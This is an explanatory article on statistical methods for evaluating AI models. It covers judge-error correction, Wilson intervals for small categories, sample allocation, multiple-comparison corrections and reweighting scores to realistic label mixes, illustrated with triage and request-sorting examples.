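Correcting with shared recalls made a wrong estimate much worse, and the interval would have given readers false confidence. Using separate recalls removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful, because dividing by a J near zero magnifies the noise. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval also missed the true value. Results were much the same with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B.

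The two failures have different causes. A weak judge provides little information about which answers are right, and no formula can recover the rest. A judge whose error rates differ between two models, perhaps because one model makes subtler mistakes, breaks the assumption that recalls are constant across models. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their case for J also depends on this assumption.

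Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. These checks would have clearly exposed the problem in biology, but they can miss smaller ones. In mathematics, Gemma was only 0.3 points ahead, and the difference in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, compared with 4.6 points behind on the raw scores.

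The formula cannot usefully correct the defect rate when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The chatbot's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The share of conversations flagged, p, is zero, so the formula's numerator is specificity − 1, which cannot be above zero. The corrected share of conversations with a defect, θ, is therefore zero or negative, whatever the true share.

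When a gate does flag something, the estimated defect rate can depend heavily on the gate's specificity, which nobody has measured. Zhang, Wang and Lei illustrate this with a gate that catches 20% of defects and flags 10% of conversations. Half of the conversations have a defect if the gate never raises a false alarm, but only a third do if it wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

The coffee gate raised no alarms mainly because of how the developers had set it up, rather than because of the judge's ability. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes could trigger the gate, which the developers had connected only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. Measuring the judge's recalls would not have revealed this, because the figure the developers saw came from the gate. Zhang, Wang and Lei showed that the connection was missing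 by comparing the judge's logged notes with the gate's verdicts and checking the code that produces those verdicts.

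## How many cases each category needs

Breaking results down by category leaves fewer cases for each figure, so chance affects each one more. *TRIAGE* has only three adult black-tag cases. A model that gets two of them right has a measured recall of 67%, but one different answer would change that to 33% or 100%. If recall is lower on black than on red, the difference may be due to chance rather than a weakness an evaluator could explain.

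A confidence interval shows how serious the problem is. It gives the range of true recalls that are reasonably compatible with the result, and a sound method for 95% intervals produces ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time. If a model gets a share p of n cases right, the Wilson interval runs between the two values of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For two correct answers out of three, it runs from 21% to 94%, which covers both a poor model and an excellent one. Even three out of three gives 44% to 100%.

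| Cases in the category | Interval if 80% are correct | Width, points | Interval if all are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 45 | 72% to 100% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 22 | 93% to 100% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 16 | 96% to 100% |
| 500 | 76% to 83% | 7 | 99% to 100% |

An interval 20 points wide for a category's accuracy needs about 60 cases if the model gets 80% right, and just over 90 if it gets half right. Halving the width takes about four times as many cases, which is consistent with the shrinking spread of scores in Syn-STARTS.

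Many evaluators use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for tests with many questions. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Three cases allow only four possible recalls, too few to approximate that curve. For two out of three, the formula gives 13% to 120%. For three out of three, it gives 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the recall is certain.

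Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions to see how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did well at every size, and so did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For two correct answers out of three, this Bayesian interval is 19% to 93%. The simulation also drew its true accuracies evenly from 0 to 1, which favours the Bayesian method, but in further simulations with other distributions that method still generally did no worse than the simple formula.

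A large benchmark can still have too few cases in some categories to measure accuracy in them. Bowyer and colleagues point to FrontierMath, which has about 300 research-level mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

### Repeated answers and related questions

Asking a model about the same three patients a hundred times does not produce 300 cases. Scores vary partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because a model may answer the same question differently each time. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

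(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Asking each question more than once reduces only the second part of the variance. In an example from Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds in that example.

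Whether the remaining variance matters depends on whether the evaluator wants to know a model's accuracy on the questions in the test or on all similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026; NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. With enough repeats, an evaluator could know a model's recall on three black-tag cases almost exactly and still know very little about how the model would classify a fourth.

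They also recommend a statistical tool that is common in other fields, the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

where p is the chance that this model answers this question correctly. The difficulties count as random draws from a wider population of questions, which is what lets the evaluator draw conclusions beyond the test.

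Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, intervals were wider for generalised accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The mixed model gave much the same accuracies as simple averages, with narrower intervals for generalised accuracy. Those narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, which an evaluator has to check.

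The mixed model also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, but the question writers' difficulty ratings had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. An evaluator who splits GPQA by those ratings may therefore see little difference between the categories, even though the questions vary a good deal in difficulty.

A set of the models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but NIST reports that the variance had different sources. In "Penguins in a Table", answers to the same question were more consistent but there was more variation from one question to the next, so adding questions would help more. The pattern was reversed in "Formal Fallacies", where repeating each question more times would help more.

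Generalised accuracy still reflects the benchmark's label mix, so an evaluator with a different target mix also has to reweight.

Related questions can make a category look better measured than it is. If a reading test asks ten questions about one passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) on DROP, a test of that kind. Survey statisticians estimate the effect in advance by multiplying the variance by

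1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between questions from the same source.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested how shared sources affect the reliability of a score, using GSM-Symbolic, which produces many variants of a school mathematics problem from one template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Results on variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, and the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Sharing a source mattered much less for programming tasks from the same software project,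 where Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04.

### Dividing a fixed number of cases

When an evaluator reweights accuracy to a target mix, the noise in each recall carries over. If wₖ is the share of label k in the target mix, the variance of the reweighted score is

Σ wₖ² rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ

and its square root is the standard error. Suppose the invented START model, with recalls of 95%, 60%, 90% and 80%, takes the 54 adult *TRIAGE* cases. Under that set's own mix, the standard error is 4.5 points. Reweighting to equal shares raises it to 7.2 points, and the three black cases contribute 65% of the variance. Reweighting gives them more influence without adding any information about them.

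A random sample of real patients would have to be large to include enough black-tag cases. If 2% of patients are black-tag, a sample of 100 contains two on average and none about 13% of the time, and collecting 50 black-tag cases would take about 2,500 patients. The evaluator should therefore include more black-tag cases than their natural share, then weight each category's recall by its share of the target mix.

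For a fixed total number of cases, a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 gives the most precise estimate of overall accuracy. *TS-Neyman* (2026) and *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) both describe the rule as making the number of cases in each group proportional to the group's weight times the standard deviation within it. For right-or-wrong answers, this product is wₖ√(rₖ(1 − rₖ)). The table divides 200 cases for a service whose patients resemble those on the bus (70% green, 15% yellow, 10% red and 5% black). Standard errors are in percentage points.

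| Rule | Green, yellow, red, black | Error in accuracy, bus mix | Error in accuracy, building mix | Error in recall on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares as the bus | 140, 30, 20, 10 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 12.6 |
| Neyman | 111, 53, 22, 14 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| Equal numbers | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 5.7 |

Using equal numbers of cases for each label reduces precision on the bus mix by less than half a point and roughly halves the error in the recall estimate for black. It also works best if the patients come from the building. Neyman's rule is best for estimating one average under one known mix, so an evaluator who cares about each label should first set a minimum number of cases for every label and use the rule only to allocate the remaining cases.

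The gain from Neyman's rule is also modest in practice. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped questions by how uncertain another model was about them. Sampling equal or proportional numbers of questions from each group cut the average squared error by about 9% compared with random sampling, and an approximation of Neyman's rule cut it by about 16%.

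The rule also needs the recalls, which the test is meant to measure. If a model gets all three black cases right in a pilot, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the rule assigns no more cases to black. *TS-Neyman* deals with this by drawing from the range of plausible values and updating that range as results arrive.

Extra cases help only if they are a fair sample of their category. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, sampled from a set of user-rated chatbot replies and picked rejected replies about twice as often as the others. The estimates of satisfaction were wrong by about as much in large samples as in small ones. An emergency service would have the same problem if it filled its black category with cases that a previous model had got wrong.

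### Comparing two models on the same cases

The difference between two models is easier to measure than either score when both take the same test, because they face the same hard questions. Suppose model A gets 160 of 200 cases right and model B gets 150. If they had taken different tests, the five-point gap would have a standard error of 4.2 points and could easily be chance. On the same test, the evaluator can ignore the cases that both got right or both got wrong. If only A was right on 15 cases and only B on 5, the standard error is 2.2 points. If the models were equally accurate, those 20 cases would split at least this unevenly about 4% of the time, so there is some evidence that A is better.

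Pairing and repeated answers reduce noise more together than either does alone. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing or repeats, a difference between the models must be 11 percentage points to be significant. Either method alone reduces this to about 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4. Much of the noise left after pairing comes from models answering the same problem differently each time, which repeats can average out.

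The coin comparison also sets a minimum size for a category. If one model gets all three black cases right and the other gets all three wrong, the p-value is 0.25, because three tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. Even when every difference favors the same model, the models must differ on at least six cases to reach significance at the usual 0.05 level, so a category of five cases is too small.

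### Searching many categories

Searching many categories for a weak one raises the same problem as the six significance tests in Syn-STARTS, because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. When there are no real differences, twenty tests at the 0.05 level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009, *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*).

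The Bonferroni correction, which cast doubt on GPT-4's drop in Syn-STARTS, prevents most false alarms but also misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by m, and treats that result and all those before it as significant. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the results treated as significant are false. In a study of a programme for premature babies at eight sites, Gelman and colleagues found a significant effect at seven sites without correction, six with Benjamini–Hochberg and five with Bonferroni.

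Comparisons between models need the same care. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six small models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly, but only three did after correction for multiple comparisons.

*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) shows how a few cases can produce a gap between categories. The content-moderation system it examines wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless items whose language it could not identify (17%, with an interval from 5% to 45%), compared with 9% of harmless English items. One fewer mistake would have put the first rate slightly below the English rate. The difference was not significant even before correction.

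A more demanding check is to look for patterns in one part of the data and confirm them in the rest. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) did this with Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Measurement Under Selection*. They shuffled the category labels to estimate how large a gap chance could produce. On a test they had built, they confirmed that the model got 65% of questions wrong when they needed a long chain of lookups, compared with 7.5% of the others. They confirmed no patterns on samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks.

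Failing to confirm any gap is weak evidence that the model had no weak categories. In simulations with similar numbers of questions, the procedure confirmed fewer than 10% of real gaps of 5 to 15 points. A gap had to be at least 36 points for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time. The procedure also raised more false alarms than Benjamini–Hochberg, so Benjamini–Hochberg seems the better choice for the first step. Naming a few important categories before seeing any results would help more than either method, because fewer tests need less correction.

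### Borrowing strength from other categories

Evaluators often drop small groups or merge them into "other", as *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points out. Partial pooling keeps them but pulls each estimate towards the average, by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. In its simplest form, the pooled estimate is

γ × the category's own recall + (1 − γ) × the average recall, where γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

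Here σ² is the variance of the true recalls across categories and d is the sampling variance of this category's measured recall. Suppose the average recall is 85%, true recalls have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model gets one of three black cases right. If we take d to be 0.85 × 0.15/3, γ is 0.19 and the estimate rises from 33% to 75%. With 100 cases and the same measured recall, γ would be 0.89 and the estimate would be 39%.

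Gelman and colleagues prefer this pooling to correcting for multiple tests, because it makes extreme results less extreme instead of only widening their intervals. But the gain can be small. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each. Estimating each type separately gave a typical error of 8.2 points, and pooling alone barely reduced it. Adding information about how earlier models had done on the same questions and grouping related tasks cut the error to 5.9 points.

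In the example, a true recall of 33% on black would be a serious weakness, and the pooled 75% would hide it. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) describes a real case. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, ran a website comparing hospitals' death rates after heart attacks. Because small hospitals had few patients, the website's statistical model pulled their rates towards the national average of about 15%. The website therefore presented them as roughly average, although small hospitals as a group had clearly higher death rates.

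Partial pooling can help identify the worst group. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated drug trials in which the drug failed in one subgroup. Separate estimates identified that subgroup as the worst 51% of the time, and one form of partial pooling did so 63% of the time. Giving every subgroup the overall average was far worse, and its 95% intervals contained the failing subgroup's true effect only 15% of the time.

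The results of partial pooling depend on the value towards which it moves the estimates. When George and colleagues pulled each hospital's rate towards those of hospitals of similar size, the higher risk at small hospitals reappeared. A similar group for black-tag patients is hard to find because the other tags depend on different START checks, and four tags are too few to estimate σ² well. Partial pooling suits a benchmark with dozens of related subjects, but writing more black-tag cases would be better for START.

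## A sensitivity analysis by category, step by step

An evaluator with enough cases in every category can work out how a score would change in a setting with a different mix of categories. This sensitivity analysis has nine steps, most of which need only a spreadsheet.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the claim and the target mix | The decision that the score will inform | A sentence that a test could prove wrong, and a share for each label | The claim is so vague that any score supports it |
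| 2. Fix the categories | The labels, and any known differences in difficulty | A written list, dated before the test | The evaluator chooses categories after seeing the errors |
| 3. Collect cases | A minimum number for each category | A test set | Many cases share a source, or are unusually easy |
| 4. Publish the confusion matrix | The model's answers | Counts, and recalls with intervals | Some of the test's own labels are wrong |
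| 5. Reweight | The recalls and several plausible mixes | A score for each mix | Cases within a label differ between settings |
| 6. Find the extremes | A lowest and highest share for each label | The lowest and highest possible score | The limits on the shares are too narrow |
| 7. Weight errors by cost | A cost for each kind of error | An average cost per case | Someone picks costs that favour a product |
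| 8. Vary the difficulty | Easy and hard cases within each label | Separate recalls for each group | "Hard" means whatever this model got wrong |
| 9. Check the ranking | The same results for other models | The mixes and costs under which each model leads | The evaluator mistakes noise for a reversal |

These steps all use one invented example. A company wants a model to sort requests before its public chatbot answers them. The model labels each request allow (answer normally), caution (answer, but leave out risky details) or refuse.

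### Before the test

The company might start by claiming that the sorter labels at least 95% of requests correctly. It expects 95% of requests to be harmless, 4% to need caution and 1% to deserve refusal. A program that allowed every request would also be 95% accurate, which is easy to miss unless the expected mix is written next to the claim. So the company also claims that at least half of the requests the sorter refuses will deserve refusal.

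The three labels are the obvious categories. The company also splits the harmless requests into ordinary ones and ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. It makes this split before it runs the test and sees the errors.

Because requests that deserve refusal are rare, the company collects 100 requests with each label and leaves the weighting for later.

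### Counts and intervals

The sorter gives the following answers. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.

| True label | Sorter gave allow | Sorter gave caution | Sorter gave refuse | Recall | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 97 | 2 | 1 | 97% | 92% to 99% |
| Caution | 18 | 70 | 12 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| Refuse | 4 | 6 | 90 | 90% | 83% to 94% |

On these 300 items, accuracy is 85.7%. The company should publish all nine counts, because the three recalls alone would not show that the sorter errs in both directions on caution requests. Anyone with the counts can also do the remaining calculations for their own setting.

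### The score under other mixes

Weighting each category's recall by its share of the target mix gives an accuracy of 95.9%. Applying each row of the matrix to 10,000 requests shows what this accuracy would mean in use.

| True label | Allowed | Cautioned | Refused | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 9,215 | 190 | 95 | 9,500 |
| Caution | 72 | 280 | 48 | 400 |
| Refuse | 4 | 6 | 90 | 100 |
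| All | 9,291 | 476 | 233 | 10,000 |

The sorter refuses 233 requests, of which only 90 (39%) are dangerous. It refuses only 1% of harmless requests, but there are so many harmless requests that these mistaken refusals outnumber the dangerous requests it catches. The sorter's estimated accuracy meets the company's target, but the estimated share of refusals that are correct falls well short.

Both results are uncertain. The standard error of the accuracy is 1.6 points, so the true figure could easily be below 95%. The estimate for refusals is much weaker, because the 1% comes from a single test item. The interval for that rate runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, so the sorter might refuse from 17 to 518 harmless requests in 10,000. Even if the other rates in the matrix were exact, the share of refusals that are right could be between 14% and 58%.

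Testing equal numbers of cases for each label is a sensible default for measuring recalls but a poor design for this claim. If the company tested 2,000 harmless requests and the sorter refused 20, the range would shrink to between 62 and 146 wrongly refused requests in 10,000.

The company also doubts that every week will look like the expected one, so it tries other mixes.

| Mix (allow, caution, refuse) | Accuracy | Refused per 10,000 | Refusals that are right |
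|---|---|---|---|
| Expected week (95%, 4%, 1%) | 95.9% | 233 | 39% |
| Many medical questions (84%, 15%, 1%) | 92.9% | 354 | 25% |
| Wave of misuse (85%, 5%, 10%) | 95.0% | 1,045 | 86% |
| Equal shares | 85.7% | 3,433 | 87% |

A handful of scenarios can miss the worst case. To find it, the company sets limits on each label's share: 80% to 97% for allow, 2% to 15% for caution and 0.5% to 10% for refuse. It starts with the minimum for every label, which adds up to 82.5%. To find the lowest accuracy, it gives as much as possible of the remaining 17.5 points to the label with the lowest recall, then moves on to the next lowest. Caution rises to its limit of 15% and refuse gets the last 4.5 points, so the mix is 80% allow, 15% caution and 5% refuse, with 92.6% accuracy. Starting with the highest recall instead gives the highest accuracy, 96.4%, at 97% allow, 2% caution and 1% refuse.

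Accuracy varies by less than four points over this range, but the share of refusals that are correct varies from 15% to 89%. An evaluator should therefore find the lowest and highest values of every figure in the claim. A company that did this only for accuracy would wrongly conclude that the label mix hardly matters to it.

### Costs and harder cases

The sorter makes 415 errors on the 10,000 requests, and some do more harm than others. Suppose we score that harm in points. For a harmless request, a needless warning scores 1 and a refusal 5. For a request that needs caution, a refusal scores 2 and a normal answer 5. For a request that should be refused, a cautious answer scores 50 and a normal answer 100. The sorter's errors then total 1,821 points, compared with 12,000 for allowing every request. The ten dangerous requests it failed to refuse make up 2% of the errors but 38% of the points.

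The company then uses its split of the 100 harmless requests in the test. The sorter allowed all 80 ordinary requests and 17 of the 20 that sounded alarming. If 2% of real harmless requests sound alarming, accuracy at the expected mix is 98.4%. If 40% do, perhaps because a chemistry course has adopted the chatbot, accuracy is 93.0%. That difference of more than five points is larger than the full range produced by changing the label mix. The 93.0% is rough, because the recall of 17 out of 20 has an interval from 64% to 95%.

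Difficulty also mattered more than the mix for GPT-3.5 in the Syn-STARTS experiment. The evaluator, or a model outside the test, should sort the cases by difficulty in advance. If "hard" means the cases the tested model got wrong, its recall on them is zero by definition.

### Whether the ranking holds

Suppose a rival sorter, B, takes the same test as the company's sorter, A. B's counts, in the same order as before, are 99, 1 and 0 for requests it should allow; 30, 62 and 8 for those that call for caution; and 12, 10 and 78 for those it should refuse.

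| Measure | Sorter A | Sorter B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, equal shares | 85.7% | 79.7% |
| Accuracy, expected mix | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Refusals that are right, expected mix | 39% | 71% |
| Cost of errors per 10,000 requests | 1,821 | 2,459 |

A would score six points higher than B on a benchmark with equal shares, but B is more accurate at the expected mix. Within the company's limits, the difference ranges from 1.7 points in B's favour to 0.4 points in A's. However, B's lead depends on a difference of two harmless requests out of 100, which is too small to rule out chance.

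A has the lower total penalty, because B fails to refuse 22 of every 100 dangerous requests and A only 10. The company can check how much this result depends on the penalties it chose by scaling those for dangerous requests up and down. A's total stays lower as long as the penalty for a normal answer to a dangerous request is above about 36 points and the penalty for a cautious answer is half that. The people responsible may find it easier to agree that the penalty for a normal answer should be above 36 than that it should be exactly 100.

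When a test combines several collections, the evaluator should also drop each one in turn and rank the models again, as *AcuityBench* does.

### Where target mixes come from

The log of a system already in use can give a misleading estimate of the label mix, because it records the labels that the system gave, and some of those are wrong. *Revision of the Protocol of the Telephone Triage System in Tokyo, Japan* covers 196,119 calls to a line that advises people how urgently they need care. The protocol put 36% of them in red, its most urgent category. Nurses moved more than a quarter of those callers to a lower category and passed 29,039 on to ambulance dispatchers. Among the transferred patients with a recorded outcome, hospitals later classed about two thirds as mild cases and fewer than 2% as severe or worse. The protocol may be cautious on purpose, and a doctor in a hospital knows more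 than a nurse on the telephone, but 36% would still be a bad estimate of the share of callers with a serious illness.

The most reliable correction is to have people label a random sample of the log. Lipton and colleagues propose a method that takes less work, which uses the confusion matrix to estimate the mix from the sorter's decisions. Suppose the sorter allowed 92.91% of requests, cautioned 4.76% and refused 2.33%. Each figure is the sum of the three unknown shares, each multiplied by a known rate, so the company can solve three equations to recover the mix of 95%, 4% and 1%.

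This method is fragile when a label is rare. If the sorter refused 2% of harmless requests and cautioned 1%, the reverse of the test's rates, it would refuse 3.28% of the logged requests. Solving the equations with the test's rates would then give 2.2% as the share of dangerous requests, more than twice the true figure.

A short log can also be unrepresentative. Masanneck, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) built the 124 test cases in *Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors* from one randomly chosen day at an emergency department in Düsseldorf. Experts rated 27% of the cases green and 19% orange, the second most urgent of five levels. In the department's 2022 records, the shares were 49% and 10%. About a fifth of the test cases would have to change level to match the 2022 distribution, though Masanneck and colleagues call the two distributions similar.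 If a model's best and worst recalls are 35 points apart, that shift could change its accuracy by up to seven points. Part of the difference between the distributions may come from the labelling, since experts rated the test cases and ordinary staff presumably rated the 2022 patients.

A new system has no log, so its developers have to use records from similar services or ask experts. It is better to ask an expert for the lowest and highest believable share of each label than for one best guess, because the analysis requires a range. For the limits to be compatible, the minimums must add up to at most 100% and the maximums to at least 100%. Better records may become available later. A March 2026 NIST report on monitoring AI systems after release, based on three workshops and a literature review, notes repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

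### How far real disasters differ

Published tag counts from mass-casualty incidents look very different from those in the adult *TRIAGE* cases. *Evaluation of Nurse-Led Sono-Triage in Identifying the Under-Triage Rate Among Yellow-Triage Patients* reports on 1,609 patients whom an Indian trauma centre received in four incidents. *Wearable Proximity Sensors for Monitoring a Mass Casualty Incident Exercise* gives the planned tag mix for 134 actors in a drill. The last column of the table shows the result of reweighting the recalls that Franc and colleagues measured for GPT-4.

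| Source | Green | Yellow | Red | Black | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult *TRIAGE* cases | 33.3% | 20.4% | 40.7% | 5.6% | 70.0% |
| Four incidents in India | 46.7% | 44.2% | 8.7% | 0.4% | 62.2% |
| Planned exercise | 64.2% | 20.1% | 11.2% | 4.5% | 66.7% |

Red is the largest group in *TRIAGE* but makes up less than a tenth of the Indian patients, while the share of yellow more than doubles. GPT-4 was worst at yellow, so its accuracy would fall by almost eight points, about twice as much as in the Syn-STARTS experiment. This assumes that its recall for each category would stay the same with real patients, which is doubtful, but it gives an idea of how much a realistic change in label mix can affect accuracy.

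The Indian figures probably leave out people who died at the scene, since all six black-tagged patients were dead on arrival. Some of the tags were also wrong. When nurses scanned 438 of the yellow-tagged patients with ultrasound, they found that eight should have been tagged red.

In other incidents, the recorded tags have been much less accurate. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* describes a rail crash in California that injured 148 people. Responders using START gave a red tag to every patient who needed one, but only 9.1% of their red tags were right. They therefore tagged eleven times as many patients red as they should have. The published rates for green imply that about 120 of the 148 should have had a green tag.

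Even careful records have gaps. *Digital coordination in mass casualty incidents* (Brauckmann, Ringe and Caviglia, 2026) examined 73 incidents around Hannover, most of them traffic accidents. The tag of the first patient to leave the scene was missing from 66% of the records. The region has used two computer systems side by side since 2021. One recorded an average of 11 casualties per incident and the other 6.5, although both show mostly yellow and green patients and almost no black ones. Germany has no national register of such events, according to *A novel laypeople mass-casualty assessment algorithm*. That study simulated 30 incidents by drawing patients at random from a government collection of cases, so its incidents reflect that collection's mix.

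The mix also depends on the rule that defines the labels. *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* applied three triage rules to the same simulated patients. START tagged 10% of them yellow, while the other two rules tagged 22% yellow. An evaluator who borrows a mix from another service should check that the service sorts its patients by the same rule.

### When nobody knows the mix

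If the evaluator knows nothing about the label mix, the sorter's accuracy in use could be anywhere from 70% to 97%, its lowest and highest recalls. The evaluator should then publish the recalls and make no claim about accuracy in use. Balanced accuracy can still be used to track versions of a system, as long as nobody presents it as a forecast.

A decision may still be possible, because it often depends only on which side of a threshold the mix falls. Suppose four requests need caution for every one that deserves refusal. Then at least half of the sorter's refusals will be right if more than about 2.1% of requests deserve refusal. Someone who has run a similar service may be unable to estimate that share but quite sure it is below 2%.

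The company could also release the system to a small group, label a sample of their requests and repeat the analysis. It would have to keep doing this after the full release, because people who want dangerous answers will learn how the sorter behaves and change what they ask.

### What NIST's draft covers

The closest official guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST took comments on it until 31 March and appears not to have published a final version by early December. It has opened other evaluation drafts for comment, including *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) in November.

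Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft practice by practice. Several of the draft's practices match steps of the procedure above: defining objectives before choosing a benchmark, quantifying uncertainty and qualifying claims. Under the draft, evaluators should also "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Item-level results that include the true labels would let a reader build the confusion matrix and do the rest of the analysis.

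The draft's sensitivity analyses concern the test's settings, such as the wording of the prompt. The Princeton researchers don't discuss recalculating a score under another label mix either. The draft lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. The researchers want NIST to go further, and they recommend that evaluators report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were.

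The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil society groups asked for results by category, with a category for each group of people that civil rights law protects. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) proposes this and monitoring after release as part of stricter standards for areas such as housing, lending and healthcare. When NFHA had earlier tested whether language models steer home buyers of different races towards different houses, its staff had to read the raw data to find failures that the automatic scoring missed.

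*Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. It tells evaluators to say in advance what they are measuring and to measure its components separately. It also notes that a company screening job applicants might prefer high recall, to avoid missing strong candidates, or high precision, to filter out weak ones. But it does not cover interpreting results, which includes reweighting a score for another setting.

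### What evaluators report now

Most published results lack the information this procedure needs. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and recommended representative test sets, statistical comparisons and error analysis. A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), cites its findings that only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and that 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling (taking whatever items were easy to get), which makes their label mix partly accidental.

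*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of a reply. The median benchmark had entries for three of the 28 documentation fields (10.7%). That figure probably makes the documentation look worse than it is, because much of the information comes from automatically generated descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. For the rest, a field may be empty because the software had not collected the information, even if the benchmark's makers had published it.

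Outsiders rarely check the scores. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Reuel and colleagues propose that every published score be traceable to the part of the benchmark and the scoring rule that produced it, for instance accuracy on the algebra questions of a mathematics test. A reader who also knew how many questions each part contained could then reweight the score.

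### A short reporting template

An evaluator can fit the main results of the analysis on one page, with the item-level results in a separate file.

| Item | What to write |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system and its version, the task, the setting, and the result that would prove the claim wrong |
| Target mix | The share of each label with its lowest and highest plausible value, the source and its dates, or "unknown" |
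| Categories | The list, and the date when the evaluator fixed it |
| Cases | The number in each category, where they came from, and who labelled them |
| Prompt and settings | The full prompt, the number of answers per case, and how the scoring treats refusals and malformed replies |
| Confusion matrix | All the counts, with an interval for each recall |
| Score at the target mix | The figure in the claim, with its interval, next to the score of always giving the most common label |
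| Range | The lowest and highest score within the plausible shares, and the mix that produces each |
| Costs | The cost of each kind of error, who chose it, and the value at which the decision would change |
| Difficulty | Recalls for easy and hard cases within each label |
| Ranking | Any mix or cost within the plausible range that changes which model comes first |
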